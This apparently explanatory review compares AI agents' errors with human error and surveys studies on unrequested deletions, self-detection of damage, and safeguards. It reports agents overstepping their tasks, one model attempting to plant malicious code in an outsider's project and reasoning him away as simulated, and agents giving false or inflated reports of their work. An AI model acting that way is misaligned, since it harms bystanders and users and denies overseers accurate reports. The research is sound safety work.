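*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents and similar systems. It records real harm in 81 of the 336 cases (24 percent) where a generative AI system had acted. This share depends heavily on the choice of sources, and rises to 40 percent without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Security researchers publish many vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, which lowers the share. Failures without an attacker usually become public because they did damage. Of the 92 such failures in the full catalogue, 87 caused real harm.

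Even the databases of news reports leave out many incidents that others include. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two large databases and found 30 different incidents, only six of which appeared in both. They add that reports rarely describe an agent's approval requirements consistently, so the reports often don't show whether the agent broke a rule or had no rule to follow.

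*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) began with 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and people confirmed 547 as safety failures. The researchers rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. Over 65 percent of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

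Oppenheimer and colleagues similarly found that most operator errors at internet services were configuration errors. Both kinds of work change the state of a system, so errors in them can do more damage than errors in writing a summary. But users may also give agents more of this work, and without a count of all tasks we can't separate the two explanations.

One of the 547 cases is a clearer violation than Replit's, because the rule was part of the task. A developer asked an agent to repair a live service by adding new code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the service failed to start.

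### False assumptions in failed runs

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with public reports by giving agents set tasks and recording every step. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 attempts at 89 command-line tasks, using combinations of seven models and three harnesses. An attempt counted as successful only if the system passed a set of tests at the end, and 1,184 attempts failed.

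For each failure, the researchers looked for the error that determined the outcome. A language model drafted the labels. Two people then independently reviewed every step, and their labels matched closely before they discussed and settled any disagreements.

The most common cause, at 30.7 percent of decisive errors, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. In one run, an agent tried to create a folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with an administrator's powers. `sudo` was not installed, but the agent took the error message to mean that it lacked permission. It then created the folder in the wrong place, although it could have created it where the task required.

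In another run, a command to move into the project's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. GitLab's engineer had made the opposite error, assuming that a command had failed because it printed nothing. In both cases, checking the actual state would have shown whether the command had failed.

The causes in both studies roughly correspond to the human categories. The counts from Zhong and colleagues overlap, unlike the percentages from Zhao and colleagues.

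| Human category | Public reports (Zhong and colleagues) | Failed runs (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Incorrect tool use: 27 | Reasonable strategy, carried out wrongly: 8.8 percent |
| Lapse | Instruction lost from context: 28 | No separate figure |
| Lapse or violation | Instruction ignored: 38 | Stated requirement ignored or forgotten: 14.9 percent |
| Mistake | Wrong goal: 76; wrong scope: 50 | False premise: 30.7 percent; missing knowledge: 24.0 percent; misread output, ignored evidence or acted too early: 12.2 percent |

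By this mapping, mistakes make up about two-thirds of the decisive errors in the failed runs (30.7 + 24.0 + 12.2 = 66.9 percent). Most of the rest are ignored requirements, slips and obstacles in the environment, such as a missing service. These obstacles were the main cause in 8.8 percent of cases.

The mapping is loose in places, because a model can carry out a reasonable strategy wrongly when it lacks a skill, which is different from a skilled person's slip. The study used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models would probably succeed at many more of the tasks. All of these failures left a task unfinished, but most destroyed nothing. They are relevant because a false premise about a folder becomes dangerous when the next command is a deletion, as it was at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS.

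### Out-of-scope actions on harmless tasks

An agent can also finish its task but do damage along the way, and a test of the final result would count that run as a success. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an action overeager if the user's request did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive.

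In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but contains the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the example deleted `.env.old`.

Qu and colleagues tested each scenario with three fixed scripts that represented cautious, moderate and overeager behaviour. They kept a scenario only if the task could be completed safely and the overeager script set off more of the scenario's traps than the cautious one. The final study had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, using four agent products and six models, with permission checks switched off.

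They also tested whether stating the boundary helps. Each scenario had two versions of the request, identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went out of scope in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1 percent of those without it. The paper's significance test implies that the 17.1 percent was 13 of 76 pairs, a small sample, but removing the passage increased the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model the agents had in common.

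This seems to conflict with the Replit case, where eleven warnings in capitals failed to stop the agent. One likely reason is that the benchmark placed the boundary in the request for a single short task, while Lemkin's freeze had to last through days of work. The benchmark's passage also named what the agent could touch, and a general order to change nothing may be harder to apply when the user keeps asking for help.

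The type of error also depends on whether anyone has told the agent explicitly what it may delete. Deleting `.env.old` is a mistake about what the user wanted if nobody has stated a boundary, but a violation if the file falls outside a stated one.

The harness also made a large difference. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI went out of scope in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which is designed to stop and ask before continuing, went out of scope in 0.2 to 4.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the harness.

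Which harness is safest seems to depend on the test. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, ran 10,000 harmless tasks and found overeager actions in 19.5 percent of them. OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination of harness and model, at 57.2 percent. The new test also counted files that agents added or deleted without being asked, and it made small changes to the requests and files to put extra pressure on the agents.

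The 19.5 percent is also not an estimate of ordinary use, because the program that chose the tasks learned which kinds most often made an agent go wrong and then picked more of them. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but it raises the average above that of a random sample of the same tasks.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary programming tasks and counted unrequested deletions separately. When agents only had to write code, they made unrequested deletions in at most 0.5 percent of attempts. When the task was to delete, move or add files, two of the agents, OpenHands and smolagents, made them in 8 to 24 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

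Part of that gap comes from the tasks. In some, the agent had to find the one file that did not belong in a folder and delete it, so a wrong guess counted as an unrequested deletion. Such a mistake about the target needs a different remedy from deleting extra files on purpose. The models were also from 2025. Still, the difference between the two kinds of task is so large that a single deletion rate for an agent would mostly depend on how much of its work involved managing files.

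## How often agents notice the damage they have done

An agent that deletes the wrong files can still limit the harm if it notices quickly or tells the user what happened. Recognising a dangerous command before running it, noticing damage afterwards and reporting it truthfully are separate abilities. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume without checking what it held, but later correctly listed rules it had broken. In this section, an agent "notices" a problem if its text or next actions respond to it, because we can't observe noticing directly in a language model.

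### Before running the command

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a program that should only have checked the code for problems also deleted source files. They gave the tasks to Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the agents could easily have read most of them before running the command.

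Agents spotted the danger beforehand in only two of the 44 combinations of agent and task. Claude Code once took apart a compiled program, Copilot once read the scripts behind a command, and each then asked the user before going on. Codex asked for permission every time, but only because its sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, had blocked the command, and it didn't mention the hidden effect when it asked. In three tasks the damage came from a single short script that anyone could read, and Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI all ran it anyway. A person asked to run a routine check might well have done the same.

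Agents' estimates of their chance of success give little warning of failure. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares these estimates with the results. The agents succeeded at 22 to 35 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, and all of them overestimated their chances both before and after the work.

### After the damage

In the public reports of agents misusing files, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction was known. It acknowledged the harm in 21 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent, for example by inventing test results or steps for recovering the data. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The 21 percent may overstate how often agents notice damage on their own, because some probably acknowledged it only after the user complained.

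These reports don't show how long an error goes unnoticed, but Zhao and colleagues measured this in their 1,184 failed command-line runs. They marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, where a step is one piece of reasoning and one action. The first visible sign came at about step 16, some ten steps later. The agent usually had much less time than that to recover, with a median of one step.

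In the run where a command to enter the project's folder failed silently, the error occurred at step 2, but nothing looked wrong until step 23, when another program reported that the agent was not in a project folder.

Agents can also see signs of an error and not act on them. Such signs appeared about as often in successful runs (74 percent) as in failed ones (72 percent). Where they appeared, agents responded in time in 92 percent of the successful runs but only 37 percent of the failed ones. Part of this gap is to be expected, because a run in which the agent ignores a serious error is likely to fail. In many failed runs, the first sign also came too late to help. Still, in 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

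Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. They report that agents corrected themselves in 20 percent of "operational execution errors", such as malformed commands and wrong paths.

The 20 percent must be a share of the operational errors with a visible resolution, a much smaller group than all operational errors. Operational errors made up 2.87 percent of the episodes, or about 463, and 20 percent of those would be about 93 self-corrections. But the study found only about 45 self-corrections of any kind, which is 2.99 percent of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution.

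In 91 percent of visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. This figure probably makes agents look worse than they are, because an error that an agent fixes before anyone complains would usually not count as an episode.

### What the output reveals

Agents corrected more of the operational errors because the command line usually exposes them. A wrong path produces an error message, which the harness passes to the model, but a deletion aimed at the wrong database often produces none. An administrator might still learn about the deletion from a colleague or a website that stops loading, but an agent usually receives only the output of its own commands. If that output doesn't show the effect, the agent has to run another command to look for it.

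*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the same difference in software that companies use to manage stock and orders. The software rejected wrong field names and badly formed requests, so the agent could see those errors. It accepted poor business decisions without returning an error, and the agent almost always reported success. In one case the agent arranged for damaged circuit boards to be stored in a fridge, though nothing in the system called for refrigeration.

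The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable outside feedback. Similarly, when Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Code which files each command had changed, it undid the damage in 8 of their 11 tasks.

### Errors in the model's own work

Even when the evidence is in front of it, a model may judge its own work too kindly. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting the same error either into the model's own answer or into the user's message. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which a model's success rate falls when the error appears as its own. If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is the user's and 28 percent when it is the model's own, the blind spot is:

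1 − 28 ÷ 80 = 65 percent

Across 14 models, the blind spot for their own errors averaged 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, so the models could often correct the error but did not do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training data that seldom shows people making a mistake and then correcting it.

None of those 14 models was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and most current agents use them. The inserted errors were also artificial. Tsui separately tested errors that models had really made and left uncorrected. When these were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. The rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge.

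*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their own code fixes less accurately when they rate them in the same conversation in which they wrote them, and that reasoning does not remove this problem. Models wrote fixes for software faults and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and the researchers compared the ratings with test results. When a model saw its fix in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, a working fix had a 99 percent chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. That chance fell to 92 percent when the model rated the fix as a follow-up in the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. Much of the drop came from higher ratings for faulty fixes.

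The bias also affected judgments of danger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just generated, much as an agent does when it checks its own deletion. This pattern may explain why the bias persists in reasoning models that correct the errors Tsui inserted.

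### Whether agents report damage truthfully

Users may read only an agent's final report on its work. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compared these reports with the actual changes to the data. They gave small open models ordinary tasks with hidden hazards, such as freeing disk space or clearing out a test area that could be confused with live data. In the main set of trials, the agents did damage 739 times.

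In 123 of those trials the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it reached the limit of 15 turns first. The scoring program flagged 49 of the other 616 reports as missing or denying the change, but 23 of these turned out to be accurate when the researchers read them. That leaves:

123 + 26 = 149 of 739, or 20 percent, without a usable account

The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not reread the reports that passed the automatic check. But most of the known failures occurred because the agent ran out of turns, and a harness could address this by reserving a turn for the report.

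Larger models can also write misleading reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents using 12 recent models to review collections of files and say what they had covered. The files fitted within each model's context, and a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, in 27 percent it didn't mention the gap, and in 20 percent it admitted that the review was incomplete.

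Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed 58 percent of the faults the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32 percent. The researchers designed the tasks to make a thorough review demanding, so these rates probably don't apply to shorter jobs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. In one session, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

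| Study | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues | Written report missed or denied the damage | At least 4 percent of written reports on damage |
| Zhong and colleagues | False account after harm | 11 percent of public reports with a known reaction |
| Kaya and colleagues | No usable account of the damage | At least 20 percent of trials with damage |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claimed success with made-up evidence | 26 percent of failed runs |
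| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim | 37 percent of reports in real sessions |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a full review, or silence about the gap | 80 percent of incomplete reviews |

Much of the variation comes from the studies' different definitions. Kaya and colleagues' scoring program generally accepted a report that named a changed object, even if the rest of the report was misleading, while Yang and colleagues counted a single wrong number as a failure. Only Kaya's and Zhong's teams looked specifically at accounts of damage.

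An agent that falsely reports success may not have noticed the damage. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder, for example, would have sincerely reported success at step 20, as far as a model can be sincere. In the failed runs, however, 84 percent of the made-up success claims began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they did not test this.

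### Why human and agent rates are hard to compare

In laboratory studies, people detected about 70 to 86 percent of their own errors. In public reports of harm done by agents, the agent acknowledged the harm in 21 percent of cases. The two figures can't be compared directly because the laboratory studies tried to count every error, including those people fixed at once, while the public reports mostly cover errors that did harm.

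Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors that could destroy data, and notices and repairs 900 before they do any harm. Users report the other 100, and the agent acknowledges 21 of those. The public reports would suggest a detection rate of 21 percent, but the true rate would be:

(900 + 21) ÷ 1,000 = 92 percent

If the agent had made only the 100 harmful errors, the reports would look the same and the true rate would be 21 percent. We can't tell from the reports which case is closer to reality.

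Airline pilots' incident reports are a closer match, since they also leave out most errors that someone fixed immediately. In those reports, the pilot who made the error caught it in 24 percent of cases. The similarity to the agents' 21 percent is probably a coincidence, because these pilots caught their errors unaided, while an agent may acknowledge one only after a complaint.

People also have more time than agents to notice a mistake. An administrator may remember on the way home that she never made the backup. An agent's run ends when it finishes the task or reaches its limit, and after that the agent can't notice anything unless someone resumes the session.

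A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and count every error, including the ones they fixed. Rizzo and colleagues counted people's errors this way in their database experiment. Zhao and colleagues come closest for agents, but in the failed runs they labelled only the error that decided the outcome, so their figures don't show what share of all errors the agents caught.

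## Whether agents fail as people do

Nobody seems to have given people and agents the same dangerous commands and compared their errors. But researchers have given people and language models the same puzzles, and have compared agents' failures with known causes of human error. Hospitals, airlines and banks designed their safeguards around the ways people fail, and those safeguards are more likely to work for agents if agents fail in the same ways and for the same reasons.

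### Twelve causes of human error

Aviation trainers use a list of twelve common causes of human error, known as the "dirty dozen". *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) matches each cause with a counterpart in AI agents.

| Cause of human error | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Lack of communication | It gets too little information, or its output is incomplete or unclear |
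| Lack of teamwork | It does not fit in properly with the system's other agents |
| Lack of assertiveness | Its output is not relevant enough for whoever uses it next |
| Complacency | It relies on its training when newer information is available |
| Fatigue | The task needs more context than it can process |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than it can respond |
| Lack of knowledge | It has no access to the right reference material, or its knowledge is out of date |
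| Lack of resources | It has no access to the tool it needs |
| Lack of awareness | It misses subtleties, or events since its training |
| Distraction | Something in its context leads it to neglect a rule |
| Pressure | It puts speed before accuracy |
| Norms | Norms it absorbed in training conflict with the rules of the job |

Some of these matches are close. A mechanic and an agent can both work from an outdated manual, or report a job as finished when they have done only part of it. Fatigue is a looser match. An agent's equivalent of fatigue comes from the amount of text in its context, not from hours of work, and a user can clear that context in a moment by starting a new session, whereas a tired pilot needs sleep.

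Even so, the underlying problem seems to be real. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of 27 papers, lists the build-up of context as a cause of failure separate from poor planning and misuse of tools. There is also evidence for distraction. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) finds four recurring failures in 900 records of agents at work, all of which would probably be familiar to a manager of new employees: acting before checking the facts, replacing missing items with plausible substitutes, reasoning wrongly because of irrelevant data, and breaking down when the task becomes demanding.

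Bellay and colleagues did not test their list, and its headings are so broad that almost any failure would fit one of them. They also describe ways agents differ from people. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what an agent does, and an agent may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and then do it.

### Similar errors on the same questions

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) provide more direct evidence that models fail as people do in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They asked 142 people and 46 language models two-choice questions about everyday events. In one, stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The stew should get colder because it isn't on the stove, but fewer than 1 percent of people chose that answer. When the question was about coffee instead of stew, 79 percent got it right.

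People answered 71 percent of the main set of questions correctly. Gemma 4 12B, a small model that anyone can download, got 61 percent right and had trouble with much the same kinds of question. Its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was the highest of the 46 models, so a typical model would be less similar to people.

These errors resemble the ones Reason called "strong but wrong", since turning on a stove usually does make food warmer. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the parts of Gemma that respond to particular content, such as whether an object is a painting or a mountain, its answers became much less like people's. Switching off the parts that respond to abstract relations, such as "north of", had much less effect. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns, though they could look inside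 only the models.

The strongest models made fewer of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87 percent, and their answers were less like people's. Many agents now run on models at least this capable, so they may also resemble people less.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied the kinds of error people and models make on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human answers came from a collection with more than 1,700 participants, and the model answers came from two reasoning models, one of them run at three levels of effort.

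For each wrong answer, the researchers took a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model make small edits to it. They kept an edited program if it produced exactly the same wrong answer, because its rule might be the one the solver had followed. They found such a program for about half of the people's wrong answers and 51 to 63 percent of the models'.

People and models both tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one or fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver had to colour the least common shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, which was correct in the first two examples but not in the third. Relying on the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for both, making up 45 percent of the human errors that the method could reproduce and 43 to 64 percent of the models'. An administrator makes the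 same type of error when they assume that nobody needs a database because it hasn't changed for ninety days.

The researchers left out answers that looked like errors in carrying out a rule, so the study provides little evidence about slips. Even among the remaining errors, skipping a single drawing or colouring step was more common in people (about 12 percent) than in models (2 to 9 percent).

### Different puzzles and less varied errors

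People and models made similar types of error but often failed on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34. The models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82, but some of that agreement comes from comparing one model with itself at different levels of effort. A company therefore can't assume that a task its staff find easy will be safe for an agent.

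Models' errors also seem to be less varied than people's. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 students' answers to 14 school mathematics problems and had models write 224 answers in the style of students. They converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how distinctly the passages fell into groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means tighter and more separate groups, the models' errors scored 0.52 and the students' 0.33. Some of the difference may come from wording, because models tend to phrase things alike.

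### Stating a rule and then misapplying it

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and write down their reasoning in four parts: their estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would make it worth matching the bet, the rule for deciding, and the decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance at 42 percent and the minimum at 16.7 percent. It correctly stated that it should raise if its chance was more than five percentage points above the minimum, but then decided only to match the bet because its hand was of "marginal strength".

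Misapplied rules like this accounted for about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, but only 8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Haiku was more cautious than the rule required in 99.5 percent of its 218 cases. If the model had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions.

A cautious person could also fail this way, by stating a bold rule and then hesitating to follow it. The agents differed more clearly from people in how rarely they made slips. Haiku's action contradicted its stated decision only 0.7 percent of the time. A cruder method, which guessed the decision from phrases in the model's reasoning, gave 26 percent, because the reasoning often mentioned options that the model went on to reject. Anyone looking for slips in an agent's text could overcount them in the same way.

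### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 risky situations. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Each model faced the same situations in three forms:

- When the researchers briefly described the action and asked whether it was risky, every model answered correctly more than 98 percent of the time.
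- When a model saw the full record of an agent taking the action, it recognised the risk in 60 to 88 percent of cases.
- When a model had to continue the task from just before the action, it acted completely safely in only 5 to 26 percent of cases.

The design exaggerates the gap. The correct answer to the first two questions was always yes, so a model that called everything risky would have had a perfect score on them. The situations also came from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so safe behaviour was likely to be rare. But a reminder about safety raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe actions from 18 to 55 percent, which suggests that the model had relevant knowledge it wasn't using.

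The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a similar gap after a serious incident in July 2026. While the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model described this person as a simulated part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation from just before the attack. The model worked from a summary of its earlier steps, to which the researchers added evidence that the person was real and uninvolved. With the same summary, they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

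After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models they tested often attacked in situations where the models said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

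Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning", the psychological term for arguing towards the conclusion one wants. The model often inferred that the person was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the person was simulated. The researchers think training that favours finishing tasks may be responsible for this reasoning, but their evidence is indirect.

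People also do things they know to be wrong. The Chernobyl operators continued their test against the safety rules, and nurses skip double checks that hospital policy requires. So the gap between the model's answer and its attack doesn't by itself show that models are unlike people. But a person who had just said that an action would hurt a stranger would remember saying so. The model's answer was not in its context when it attacked, because the answer and the attack came from separate continuations of the same summary.

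The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. These later models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so they may be safer or may only act more carefully when they suspect it. Airline crews may likewise act more carefully when researchers are observing them.

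### Differences in mechanism

Many human slips come from practised movements, such as typing a familiar command into whichever window is open. An agent doesn't type by hand, so it can't feel a slip as a typist can. It may still have something like habits, because training makes it more likely to produce common sequences of text. The agent that left a tilde unquoted and deleted a home directory may have written the tilde as programmers usually do.

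Agents also forget differently from people. A person who has forgotten an instruction may recall it when something reminds them, but an agent can't recall one that the harness has dropped from its context. It can, however, reread everything still there word for word, which people can't do from memory.

Agents also work much faster than people. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, which left no time for a colleague to object. Because of this speed, an agent can make more errors a day than a person with the same error rate. Suppose an administrator and an agent each get one command in 1,000 wrong. If the administrator runs 200 commands a day, they make an error about every five days. If the agent runs 20,000, it makes about 20 errors a day.

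Finally, many companies may use copies of the same model. Suppose a misleading folder name would cause 5 percent of administrators to delete the wrong files. If 1,000 companies each have a different administrator do the job, about 50 will lose files. Now suppose the companies all use one model, and the name has a 5 percent chance of misleading it. If all copies behave identically, the average is still 50 companies, but there is a 95 percent chance that none lose files and a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

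Real copies vary from run to run, so the losses would be less extreme than this. But even different models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. This may persist as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong.

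People's errors aren't fully independent either. Most cases of British trains passing signals at danger happened at a small number of signals, and traders at three firms in Japan swapped price and quantity on similar order forms. The difference in independence between people's errors and those of copies of a model is therefore one of degree, but it could be large.

### Why the cause of an error matters

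In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, categories drawn from research on people. They stress that these labels describe behaviour "without implying a human-like mental state". The same caution applies to "motivated reasoning" and to Reason's categories.

Describing an agent's failure in human terms can also suggest the wrong cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a fault because the software around it doesn't pass on all the error messages. Someone watching might call the agent careless, but telling it to be more careful wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't receive the missing messages.

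Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a long job never to delete live data, and three hours later the agent deletes the live database. The deletion has at least three possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Similar human error | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The harness dropped the rule from the context | Forgetting the rule | Repeating the rule |
| The rule was in the context, but the model reasoned that this case was an exception | Talking oneself into an exception | Saying explicitly that the rule covers this case, or blocking deletions |
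| The model took the live database for a test copy | Misreading the server's name | Showing which database is live |

In all three rows, the human comparison suggests a sensible remedy even though the mechanism is different. But the comparison could mislead people if they took it too literally. Someone might respond to an agent's "fatigue" by giving it shorter hours instead of less text to read. A company might also treat retraining a model like retraining an employee, even though a change to the model affects every copy.

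Some of the experiments also show that how well a fix works depends on the cause of the error. When Wang told Haiku to apply its rule mechanically, the share of decisions in which it misapplied the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent. The same instruction would probably help DeepSeek-Reasoner less, because it rarely made that error. With Mythos 5, more evidence that the person was real did not stop the attacks, but an explicit ban stopped most of them, so missing information was probably not the main cause. Stating the boundary also worked well in the tests by Qu and colleagues.

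*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes how the operators of one agent system first sorted its hidden failures by where they happened. They abandoned this because the same mechanism kept causing failures in unrelated parts of the system, and one defence against that mechanism could protect all those parts. The operators, one of whom was an AI, did the sorting without an independent check.

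### Tests that would separate the two views

Researchers could give the same risky command-line tasks to two groups of administrators and to several agents, then compare which tasks each gets wrong. If agents fail as people do, their errors should match each group's errors almost as closely as the two groups' errors match each other. If agents fail in their own way, their errors should match one another's more closely than they match people's, as the models' errors did on the visual puzzles.

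A second test could look for the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. An agent could review a long list of commands in a single session, with dangerous ones making up either half of the list or 1 percent of it. If the agent shares this tendency, it should miss a larger share of the dangerous commands when they are rare. The effect should disappear if the agent reviews each command in a new session, because, unlike a person, it would then have no record of how rare the dangerous ones had been.

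Testing the gap between judging and acting needs a different experiment. Researchers could interrupt a task to ask the model whether its next action would harm anyone, and leave the answer in its context. If the model says it would and then stops, the gap arose largely because the model had been acting without that judgment in its context. If it goes ahead and finds reasons to dismiss its own answer, its behaviour looks more like human rationalisation. A comparison group would need to be asked an unrelated question at the same point, because any interruption might make the model suspect a test.

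## Permissions, limits and undo as safeguards for agents

An agent may run a destructive command because it hasn't recognised the danger, or it may run one that it would call harmful if asked. Safeguards that restrict what a command can do or make its effects reversible can help in both cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the damage an agent can do depends on its abilities, which a warning in its instructions doesn't remove.

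### Where each safeguard interrupts harm

Least privilege means giving an operator or program only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that writes sales reports could use an account that can read the database but not change it. Hard limits, such as the hard blocks on oversized trades, cap the size of actions that are otherwise allowed.

Other safeguards let the command run but make it possible to undo. Staging puts changes in a separate area and leaves the real data as it was until someone accepts them. Delayed deletion hides the data at once but erases it only after a set time. A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment, which an operator can restore later.

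| Safeguard | Step at which it interrupts harm |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Acting: the system refuses the command |
| Hard limit | Acting: the system refuses anything above a set size |
| Staging | Between the action and its effect: someone can detect the error before the real data changes |
| Delayed deletion | Correcting: the operator can cancel the deletion until the time runs out |
| Snapshot | Correcting: the operator can restore the earlier state |

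After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company Railway began delaying deletions. A delay can help even if the agent doesn't see the danger beforehand, but someone has to notice the damage before the delay ends. A ten-minute delay would have been enough for GitLab's engineer, who noticed within a second or two, but not for Cloudflare's engineers, who saw nothing wrong for an hour.

### An experiment with nine databases

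In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published an experiment on what determines how much damage an agent causes when it makes a mistake in a database. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the main data.

The first part involved no AI. A script made as many as 22 mistakes, such as deleting every order, on four databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers had marked every fiftieth row as protected, and they counted a loss as permanent if the database's own recovery tools couldn't reverse it. They expected results to differ between the databases for at least 30 percent of the mistakes, but they differed for only one.

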